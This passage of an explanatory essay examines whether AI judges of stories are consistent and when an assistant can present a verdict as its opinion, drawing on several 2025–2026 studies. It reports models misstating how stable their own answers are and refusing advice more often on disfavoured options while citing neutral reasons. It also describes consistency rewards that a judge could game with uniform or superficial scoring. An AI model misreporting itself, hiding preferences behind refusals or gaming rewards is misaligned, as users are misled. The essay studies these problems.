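Oesterheld then used the dataset to test whether consistency could serve as a training signal. People often disagree about philosophical conclusions, but they readily agree that two versions of the same critique deserve the same score. If models that score such versions the same also judge better, developers could train for good judgment without first settling the philosophical disagreements.

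Oesterheld had models slightly reword critiques and approved 398 rewrites by hand. Each judge scored every version 20 to 40 times. Oesterheld measured each judge's inconsistency as the corrected squared gap between the scores of different versions, divided by the variance of the judge's scores. The table shows how inconsistency correlated with error in ranking the critiques.

| Judges compared | Correlation | Rank correlation |
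|---|---|---|
| 32 models, without one outlier | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| The same models with the outlier | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano with 116 combinations of prompt and temperature | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with 105 combinations | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The outlier was a version of Qwen3 about ten times as inconsistent as the next least consistent model. Including it halves the ordinary correlation but barely affects the rank correlation, which ignores how extreme a value is. So across models, more consistent judges tended to make smaller errors, much as the models least sensitive to order tended to be more accurate on TASTE.

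However, the link is weak. A correlation of 0.38 means that differences in consistency account for about 14% of the variation in error. GPT-4.1 Nano was one of the most consistent models, but its error in the original ranking was 0.173, the same as for random scores. The correlation may also exist because generally capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. If so, making a weak model more consistent wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

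The GPT-5 Nano results are more directly relevant to training, because the model stays the same and only its instructions and temperature change. The correlation of 0.24 between consistency and accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. A prompt two standard deviations more consistent than average should be only about half a standard deviation more accurate on average (0.24 × 2). The true relationship could be stronger, because both quantities were measured imprecisely, which lowers the measured correlation. Haiku 3 showed no clear relationship, and the test ended early because the model was retired.

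Other studies have found judges that are very steady but quite poor. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score each of 300 answers three times. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak early model. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. The correlation with the average of nine human raters was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. On the writing questions, the correlations were 0.156 and 0.132, respectively.

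Llama was the steadier of the two models but also the less accurate. Its scores were 23 points too high on average, compared with about 10 for Qwen. Disagreement between the human raters can't explain the poor match, because they agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967. Conference reviewers and designers agree far less closely, so these answers may have been unusually easy for people to rate. Leading models would probably do better, but the test shows that a model with a 97% repeat rate can still match human ratings poorly.

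In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found something similar with fiction. They collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and Llama 3.3 70B rated the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities. Llama had a definition of each quality and a description of each score, and judged each quality in a separate conversation.

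Readers rated the human and AI stories about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 and 3.27. Llama gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. It also gave every AI story full marks for originality, value and three other qualities. Its scores for the human stories varied more, and their rank correlation with readers' scores was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

These figures probably make the judge look somewhat worse than it is. Each story had only about two human ratings, so the averages were noisy, and most of the readers were Italian speakers who could choose to read the stories in translation. Tutone and colleagues also tested only one judge, an older one. But noisy human ratings can't explain why the judge gave 100 stories in a row a perfect score. Its scores for the AI stories are perfectly repeatable, but they don't help a reader choose among them.

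### What a reward for consistency can teach

That judge also shows a risk of training for consistency. If developers reward a model only for scoring a story similarly under different wordings, the easiest way to earn the reward is to give every story nearly the same score.

Dividing the squared gap by the variance of the scores, as Oesterheld does, removes that advantage. In the earlier example, the squared gap was 0.006 and the variance was 0.03, so the ratio was 0.2. If the judge compresses all its scores into a tenth of their former range, the squared gap falls to 0.00006 and the variance to 0.0003, but the ratio is still 0.2. If every score is identical, the ratio is zero divided by zero, and the tester should treat that as a failure.

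But a judge that is consistent for a bad reason can still get a perfect ratio. A judge might give 1 to any story with an odd number of paragraphs and 0 to the rest. Rewording the question doesn't change the number of paragraphs, so the gap is zero. If half the stories have an odd number, the variance is 0.25, the largest possible on this scale, and the ratio is a perfect 0. A real model is more likely to score stories by length or polish, but its ratio would be just as good.

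Rewarding a model for consistent choices also doesn't ensure that it makes better ones. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes methods that sample several answers to a question and reward the model when those answers agree. If p is the share of samples giving each answer, the reward is the sum of p × log p over all the answers. A model that picks story A 70% of the time and story B 30% gets −0.61. It gets 0, the maximum, if it always picks the same story, even if that story is the worse one.

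Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer is reasonable in mathematics if that answer is usually right. But if the model picks one story 52% of the time and another 48%, the reward pushes it towards always picking the same one, and chance in the early samples could decide which. Before the training, a user who took 20 samples would probably have seen that the call was close, but afterwards all 20 would name the same story.

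Developers can reduce the risk by making consistency one part of a larger objective, an option that *Position* (2026) describes in its case for training on the relations between a model's answers. The rest of the objective must reward good judgment. Developers usually use human ratings for this, but a model can match those for shallow reasons too. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that simple programs using only the surface form of the texts could reproduce 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

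Chen and colleagues argue that a judge's verdict should stay the same after irrelevant edits and change after a small edit that alters the relevant quality. The paragraph-counting judge would fail the second test, because it would give a story the same score after someone had ruined the dialogue. Scrambled copies and stories with their endings cut off test a judge in the same way. These tests can catch a judge that consistently applies a rule unrelated to quality, but they can't show whether a comic story is better than a sad one when both are well made. A model trained to be consistent could settle on either answer and still pass every test.

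## Deciding whether to present a verdict as the assistant's opinion

In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer...*, Schwitzgebel (2025) asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 to name their favourite animal, in ten new chats each. They named the octopus in 37 of the 40 chats, and Gemini named the dolphin in the other three. Anyone who only repeated the question would have thought the octopus was a firm favourite.

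Schwitzgebel then started three more chats with each model by asking for its second-favourite animal. The models named the octopus in 11 of these 12 chats. When he next asked for their favourite, they mostly named crows and ravens, which came up eight times.

The octopus can't be both a model's favorite animal and its second favorite. Perhaps it is just the animal a model is most likely to name when asked about animals it likes, and a model that has already named it as second favorite has to pick another as favorite. When a model names the same story as both the better and the worse of two, the reason may be similar.

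In ten of the chats, the model had put the octopus second. Schwitzgebel asked whether it would have picked the octopus if the question about its favourite had come first, and every answer was no or probably not. He also asked what percentage of the time the model would name the octopus as its favourite. Grok's and ChatGPT's estimates were at or near 0%, Claude's ranged from 2% to 25%, and Gemini's were 0% in one chat and 30% in another. In the first round, Gemini had actually named the octopus 70% of the time, and the other three models had named it every time.

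So the models' judgments were unstable, and the models were also wrong about how stable they were. An assistant that says "I'd pick this story whichever one you showed me first" is making a claim about other conversations, which it has no record of. It has good grounds for the claim only if somebody has run the test and given it the result.

One reader of Schwitzgebel's post got a more accurate description from Claude Opus 4.5. The model ranked crows above octopuses, then wrote that it had "constructed" this ranking during the conversation rather than retrieved it from a stable set of preferences. This is a single chat, and the user can't learn from such a general remark how often the ranking would change.

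### Can an unstable verdict be an opinion?

On the strictest view, an unstable verdict is a random draw, and an assistant shouldn't present it as its opinion. When a critic says "I think the lighthouse story is better", listeners expect the critic to say the same tomorrow, and to somebody else. A model that uses these words misleads the user if a trivial change would have produced the opposite verdict. Another reader of Schwitzgebel's post compared the test to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, how accurate its next answer will be.

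A model that gives the same verdict in 37 of 40 tries is more consistent than a Magic 8 Ball would be. Chance plays some part in nearly every verdict a model gives, so calling a verdict a random draw doesn't distinguish one the model gives 97% of the time from one it gives 52% of the time. Anyone who wants to forbid assistants from voicing unstable verdicts still has to decide how much instability is too much.

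A model's lean offers a way to decide whether to present a verdict as its opinion. If a model picks the lighthouse story 70% of the time across orders, wordings and other conditions that shouldn't matter, one could call that 70% its opinion and each answer a noisy reading of it. The best support for this view comes from questions of fact. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number for each case could predict a model's answers to 16 prompts. They used 500 cases of each of three types: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments that might come out either way. Some prompts asked how likely the event was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet.

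Smolin and Wilder treat the number as a degree of belief, z, and assume that it sets the odds of a yes in each decision:

odds of yes = c × (z ÷ (1 − z))^b

Here b and c depend on the prompt but not on the case. Suppose c is 1 and b is 2. A belief of 60% has odds of 1.5, so the odds of a yes are 2.25 and the model answers yes 69% of the time. If b is 8 instead, the odds are about 26 and the model answers yes 96% of the time. The same belief can therefore produce steady or unsteady answers, depending on how noisily the model turns it into a choice.

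They inferred each belief from a model's answers to some of the prompts and used it to predict the answers to the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models were harder to predict, and they were often less likely to say yes when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

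This may not carry over to taste. A patient either has kidney disease or doesn't, and the prompts all concern that one fact, which the models have a good deal of information about. When a model judges a story that is new to it, it has nothing comparable to keep its answers consistent.

The lean also depends on which conditions the tester includes. Schwitzgebel's models named the octopus as their favourite in 92.5% of chats that began by asking for their favourite, and in 17% of chats that began by asking for their second favourite. Weighting the two equally gives a lean of about 55%. But hardly any users ask for a second favourite first, so weighting them by how often users ask each question would give a figure close to 92.5%. An average can also describe behaviour that never occurs. If a model always picks whichever story comes first, weighting both orders equally gives an even split between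 the stories, although the model's choice never varies within either order.

People's preferences are also often less settled than they seem. In experiments that began around 1970, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet had a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and the form of the question affects what they construct.

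If that is right, instability alone can't show that a model has no opinions, because by that standard hardly anybody would have any. The undergraduates who ranked pictures twice reversed about a fifth of their pairs in two weeks, but that doesn't mean they had no taste in pictures.

This is a good reason not to hold models to a standard that people fail. But a person who has just decided that the lighthouse story is better will usually remember deciding, and may defend the choice to a friend next week or notice that they have changed their mind. A model can't do this in a new conversation unless something from the old one carries over. One model also advises many people, who may hear opposite opinions from what they take to be the same adviser. And Schwitzgebel didn't ask people the animal questions, so we don't know how many would name the same animal for both places.

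When a model gives different verdicts in two conversations, the user may be talking to two speakers rather than one that has changed its mind. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user talks to a thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes a definition under which a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. The system doesn't need a mind, so a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat would qualify.

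*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) presents arguments against the more obvious candidates. The model is an abstract mathematical function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently across contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a conversation may pass through servers in several states while each server handles many other conversations.

Some philosophers doubt that anything lasts even through one conversation. Jonathan Birch argues that little except the transcript connects one step to the next, and that this is not enough for a speaker to persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries its internal numbers forward. When Llama 3 70B works on the 101st token of a text, 64,000 separate channels bring it information from the first 100. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in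 human-AI conversations*, also argue against Birch's view that the character a user talks to is only a projection of the user's mind.

If each conversation is a separate speaker, a model that prefers the lighthouse story on Monday and the other story on Tuesday is no more inconsistent than two critics who disagree. Another experiment by Smolin and Wilder gives this view some support. They had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This suggests that a model can settle on a position to some extent within one conversation, even if it settles on a different position in another.

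Schwitzgebel replies that this doesn't make the models' answers in the octopus test accurate. If the speaker already existed before the first question, it was wrong about what it would have said. If the first question created it, an accurate answer would have been that a different question would have created a different speaker, one that liked octopuses best, but no model said anything like that.

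A user can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs at once by telling it to play a villain. Congdon argues that this makes it more useful to describe the model as predicting what a character would say than as holding beliefs.

If a model's verdicts on two stories vary, it hardly matters to a user choosing between them whether this is like one speaker wavering or many speakers disagreeing. A user who consulted one critic picked at random from a panel would still want to know how the panel split. The model's lean across repeated runs shows the split better than a single verdict does, so it is the best candidate for what the model thinks. But it should count as a settled opinion only if the same story stays ahead when irrelevant conditions change. If reversing the order of the stories changes which one wins, the average hides a disagreement that the user would want to know about.

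### What "considered" adds

A verdict can be stable without being considered, as with the judge that scores stories by their number of paragraphs. John Rawls called moral judgments "considered judgments" if he thought them reliable enough to test ethical principles against. His *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) lists seven conditions for them, and several apply to judgments of stories with little change.

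One condition is that the judge has nothing to gain or fear from the decision. A language model has no financial stake in a story, but its training may have rewarded it for pleasing users. A verdict that becomes more favorable when the user says "I wrote it" fails this condition. Another condition is that the judge has looked carefully into the facts and heard every side. To compare two stories, the model must at least have the full text of both and give reasons that refer to things that happen in them.

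Rawls also requires stability, meaning that competent judges must give the same judgment on similar cases at other times and places. Their judgments would not count if they changed from one day to the next, or if a third of the judges decided each way and the rest didn't know. This requirement is reasonable for finding shared principles of justice, but it is too strict for literature, where we think experienced readers can disagree and still have considered opinions. An assistant's opinion of a story should stay the same in a new conversation with the same model, but it needn't match every good critic's.

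In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls again sets aside judgments made with hesitation, and describes considered judgments as those in which our moral capacities are likely to show "without distortion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, some philosophers reject the demand for confidence because discarding hesitant judgments may add to the distortion. A person with mostly extreme views might have only a faint sense that equality matters, and that could be the judgment most worth keeping.

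Requiring confidence has a more practical problem with language models, because confident wording is a poor guide to whether a verdict will recur. Grok named the octopus in all ten earlier chats, but in another it described the crow as its "genuine, consistent #1" and put its chance of naming the octopus at 0%. A tester should therefore measure how often a verdict recurs and ignore how sure it sounds.

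Rawls describes a competent judge as someone who knows, or tries to know, their own biases and tries to allow for them. The models in the octopus test couldn't do this within a conversation. A developer can do part of it for them by measuring the position bias and running each comparison in both orders.

A considered judgment, as Rawls describes it, states only which side the judge favours given the facts, not the reasons. He excludes judgments reached by deliberately applying ethical principles, because he wants to use considered judgments to test those principles. But when an assistant gives an opinion on a story, the writer will use its reasons to decide what to revise, so it matters whether those reasons actually led to the opinion.

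### Whether the reasons match the scores

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) checked whether a model's stated reasons for liking a text match how it scores texts. DeepSeek R1 first judged 30 texts, from the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to posts on anonymous forums. In its written reasoning, it often praised the best texts for precise vocabulary and word choice.

Moëll then took five famous passages, by Morrison, García Márquez, Woolf, Fitzgerald and Orwell, and damaged them in six ways. In one version, "124 was spiteful" became "124 was mean". The table shows the average drop in the score out of ten, over five runs with each passage.

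| Change to the passage | Average fall in score |
|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 |
| Rhythm flattened | 1.99 |
| Distinctive voice removed | 2.34 |
| Sentence structure simplified | 2.78 |
| All of these together | 5.64 |

Simplifying the sentences lowered the score about seven times as much as simplifying the words. A writer who took the praise for word choice at face value might spend a week on vocabulary and barely raise the model's score. With Qwen QwQ, a model from another company, simpler vocabulary also lowered the score least (by 0.40 points), though Moëll ran that comparison only once.

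The scores were quite steady. When DeepSeek R1 scored the 30 original texts five times, each text's scores typically varied by only a third of a point, so repeating the question would not have revealed the mismatch between scores and reasons.

The fall may also be small because swapping a few words damages a passage less than breaking up every sentence. The model recognised several of the famous authors in the first part of the study, and it may have penalised "mean" less because it identified the text as *Beloved*. Moëll used a single prompt and had no comparison group of human readers, who might react in much the same way. Removing the voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points but Orwell's by only 0.4, so a verdict that cites "voice" may depend on it in one case and not in another.

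A tester can run the same kind of check on a single verdict. Suppose the model prefers the lighthouse story for its dialogue. The tester makes one copy with flatter dialogue and another with similar damage to something the model didn't mention, such as the descriptions of the sea. If the dialogue is the reason, the model's preference should weaken more for the first copy. This needs many samples, because a change from 90% to 75% is hard to detect with ten. The tester can also check whether the reasons stay the same when the author label changes, since the models that judged Queneau's exercises praised and faulted the same invented words under different labels.

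If a verdict passes the stability tests but its reasons fail this test, the assistant can still truthfully report which story it prefers, but it should be more careful about saying why.

### Whether preferences predict behaviour

We would doubt a critic who said one of two stories was better but always recommended the other. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked for this kind of mismatch in five leading models. They had each model choose between every pair of 72 potential donation recipients five times, with the order balanced, and also rank 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The rankings from the two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

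In new conversations, the researchers asked the models to advise a user on which of two recipients to support. The advice correlated with the models' own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers asked the models to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. Advice on a donation is close to the original question, so some of this agreement may show only that the preferences hold when the question is reworded. That is still useful, since most people who ask for an opinion want advice.

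The preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading questions and told them that each right answer would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer computer-use tasks, none of the models showed a clear effect, though that test was too small to rule one out.

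A model's preference for a story can be real even if the model doesn't work harder on it. A good editor works as hard on a story they dislike as on one they love, and users should want the same from an assistant. The model's recommendations are a better test of its preference. If it says that the lighthouse story is better, a tester can ask in new conversations which of the two stories should go into an anthology or win a prize for craft. The criteria must match those in the original question, since a story can be better and still be wrong for a children's anthology.

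Donating to recipients that the models knew from training is also fairly different from judging two new stories. Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, and a model that reasons at length might be more or less consistent.

### A test with twelve conditions

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an assistant can present its verdict on two new stories, A and B, as its opinion. The assistant is asked about the quality of the writing, so the author's identity shouldn't matter. The tester presents the stories in both orders, with three wordings of the question that independent readers have checked and two sets of author labels. One set credits A to a person and B to an AI, and the other reverses this. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions, and ten samples of each make 120 in total.

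In one possible result, A wins nine or ten times out of ten in every condition, and 116 times in all. Ten samples are too few to prove that the true rate in a condition is at least 90%, but they make a reversal unlikely. If the model had no preference in a given condition, the chance of it picking A nine or more times would be only about 1%.

Suppose the results for another pair are as follows, where each figure is the number of times the model picks A in ten samples.

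| Order and labels | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, A credited to a person | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| A first, A credited to an AI | 8 | 9 | 7 | 24 |
| B first, A credited to a person | 7 | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| B first, A credited to an AI | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

The model picks A in 84 of 120 samples, or 70%. If the true rate were 70% in every condition, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points for each condition and about 4 for all 120 samples together. A tester who reported only "70%, plus or minus 4" would seem to have found a clear, moderate preference for A.

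But when B comes first and the prompt credits A to an AI, the model picks B 70% of the time. Pooling hides this because it combines these 30 samples with the 90 in which A does well. The standard error measures the precision of the average, not how much the rate differs between conditions. The reversal here makes the average look more precise. Some of the rates are close to 0% or 100%, where samples vary less, so the standard error of the average over these 12 conditions is actually about 3.5 points.

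Averaging over only some of the conditions can hide the reversal too. The model picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% when B does. It picks A 85% of the time when A has the human label and 55% when it has the AI label. None of these four averages shows B ahead, because B leads only when it comes first and A has the AI label.

A reversal can also arise by chance. Even if the model's true rate of picking A were 70% in every condition, A would fall behind in at least one of the 12 conditions in about 44% of tests, so it is better to compare groups of conditions than to pick out the lowest count. In the bottom row's 30 samples, a constant rate of 70% would give about 21 picks for A, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The model picked A nine times, almost five standard deviations lower, so order and labels clearly affect the verdict. The evidence that B is ahead in that row is weaker.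 A model with no preference would pick A nine times or fewer about 2% of the time, and checking four rows makes it more likely that one of them would show such a result by chance. Another 50 or so samples for that row would help settle whether B is ahead.

### What the assistant should say

If A wins in every condition, the assistant could truthfully say: "I think A is the better story, and I picked it regardless of which story came first or who I was told wrote it." It says "I think" because the test shows that its preference is steady, not that it is correct. In the other case, it could say: "I picked A more often, but my choice changed with the order of the stories and their supposed authors, so I don't have a settled preference."

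Both sentences assume that the assistant has the test results, which it can't work out by asking itself. In the octopus test, the model's estimates of how often it would give a certain answer were badly wrong. In Smolin and Wilder's test, a capable model's stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive value of all its other answers, but it was answering factual questions about whether a patient was ill or a player was the werewolf, not predicting its own answers.

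Software could collect the samples in the background before the assistant replies. It could remove the authors' names, run ten samples in each order, and give the assistant both counts. Most users don't need 120 samples, since 20 are enough to tell a firm preference from a close call. Removing the names also eliminates one source of instability, so the assistant has less to explain.

An assistant that names a winner gives the user something to act on. For the pair where A wins under every condition, hedging would be needless. For the other pair, the assistant would often name different winners to two users if the conditions of their conversations were random. A writer might submit the wrong story to a competition because of the order in which they pasted the two texts.

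Reporting the spread of verdicts avoids this, but it takes more computing and more time to read. Many readers will also take "I picked A 70% of the time" to mean that there is a 70% chance A is better, which is wrong. Saying what changed the verdict is usually more helpful than giving the percentage, since a user who learns that the order of the options affected the verdict knows not to rely on it.

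The assistant could also discuss both stories without ranking them. This suits a writer who plans to revise both, and comments on a slow opening or a confusing ending might be more consistent than a close verdict. But it gives little help to a user who has to choose one, and the comments may still imply a ranking if they praise one story more warmly. Labels can also affect the comments as much as the verdict, and Moëll's results suggest that the comments may not describe what drives the scores.

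Declining to answer may not be neutral. In Slama and colleagues' test, all five models refused more often to give advice about recipients they favored less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also changed the reason they gave. They nearly always said the choice was a personal decision when they refused to advise on the recipients they favored most, but only 51% to 61% of the time for those they favored least. A user who saw one refusal could not have known that a preference lay behind it. If an assistant declines, it should do so for a whole type of question rather than case by case.

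Hedging every answer creates a similar problem, because the user can't tell from the hedge which verdicts are steady. Schwitzgebel's impression was that answers from Claude and Gemini typically began with a disclaimer about having no real favourites and then named the octopus anyway. If an assistant adds "this is subjective, of course" both for the pair where A wins 116 times out of 120 and for the pair where the winner changes, the user will treat the two verdicts alike.

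Usually nobody has tested whether the assistant's verdict would stay the same, and the assistant has only the verdict it just reached. When comparing two stories, it can still say "Reading these two now, I prefer A" and give its reasons, because that claim covers only the present conversation. If the user asks whether it would have said the same with the stories in the other order, it should say that it doesn't know and that the user can find out by swapping them in a new conversation.
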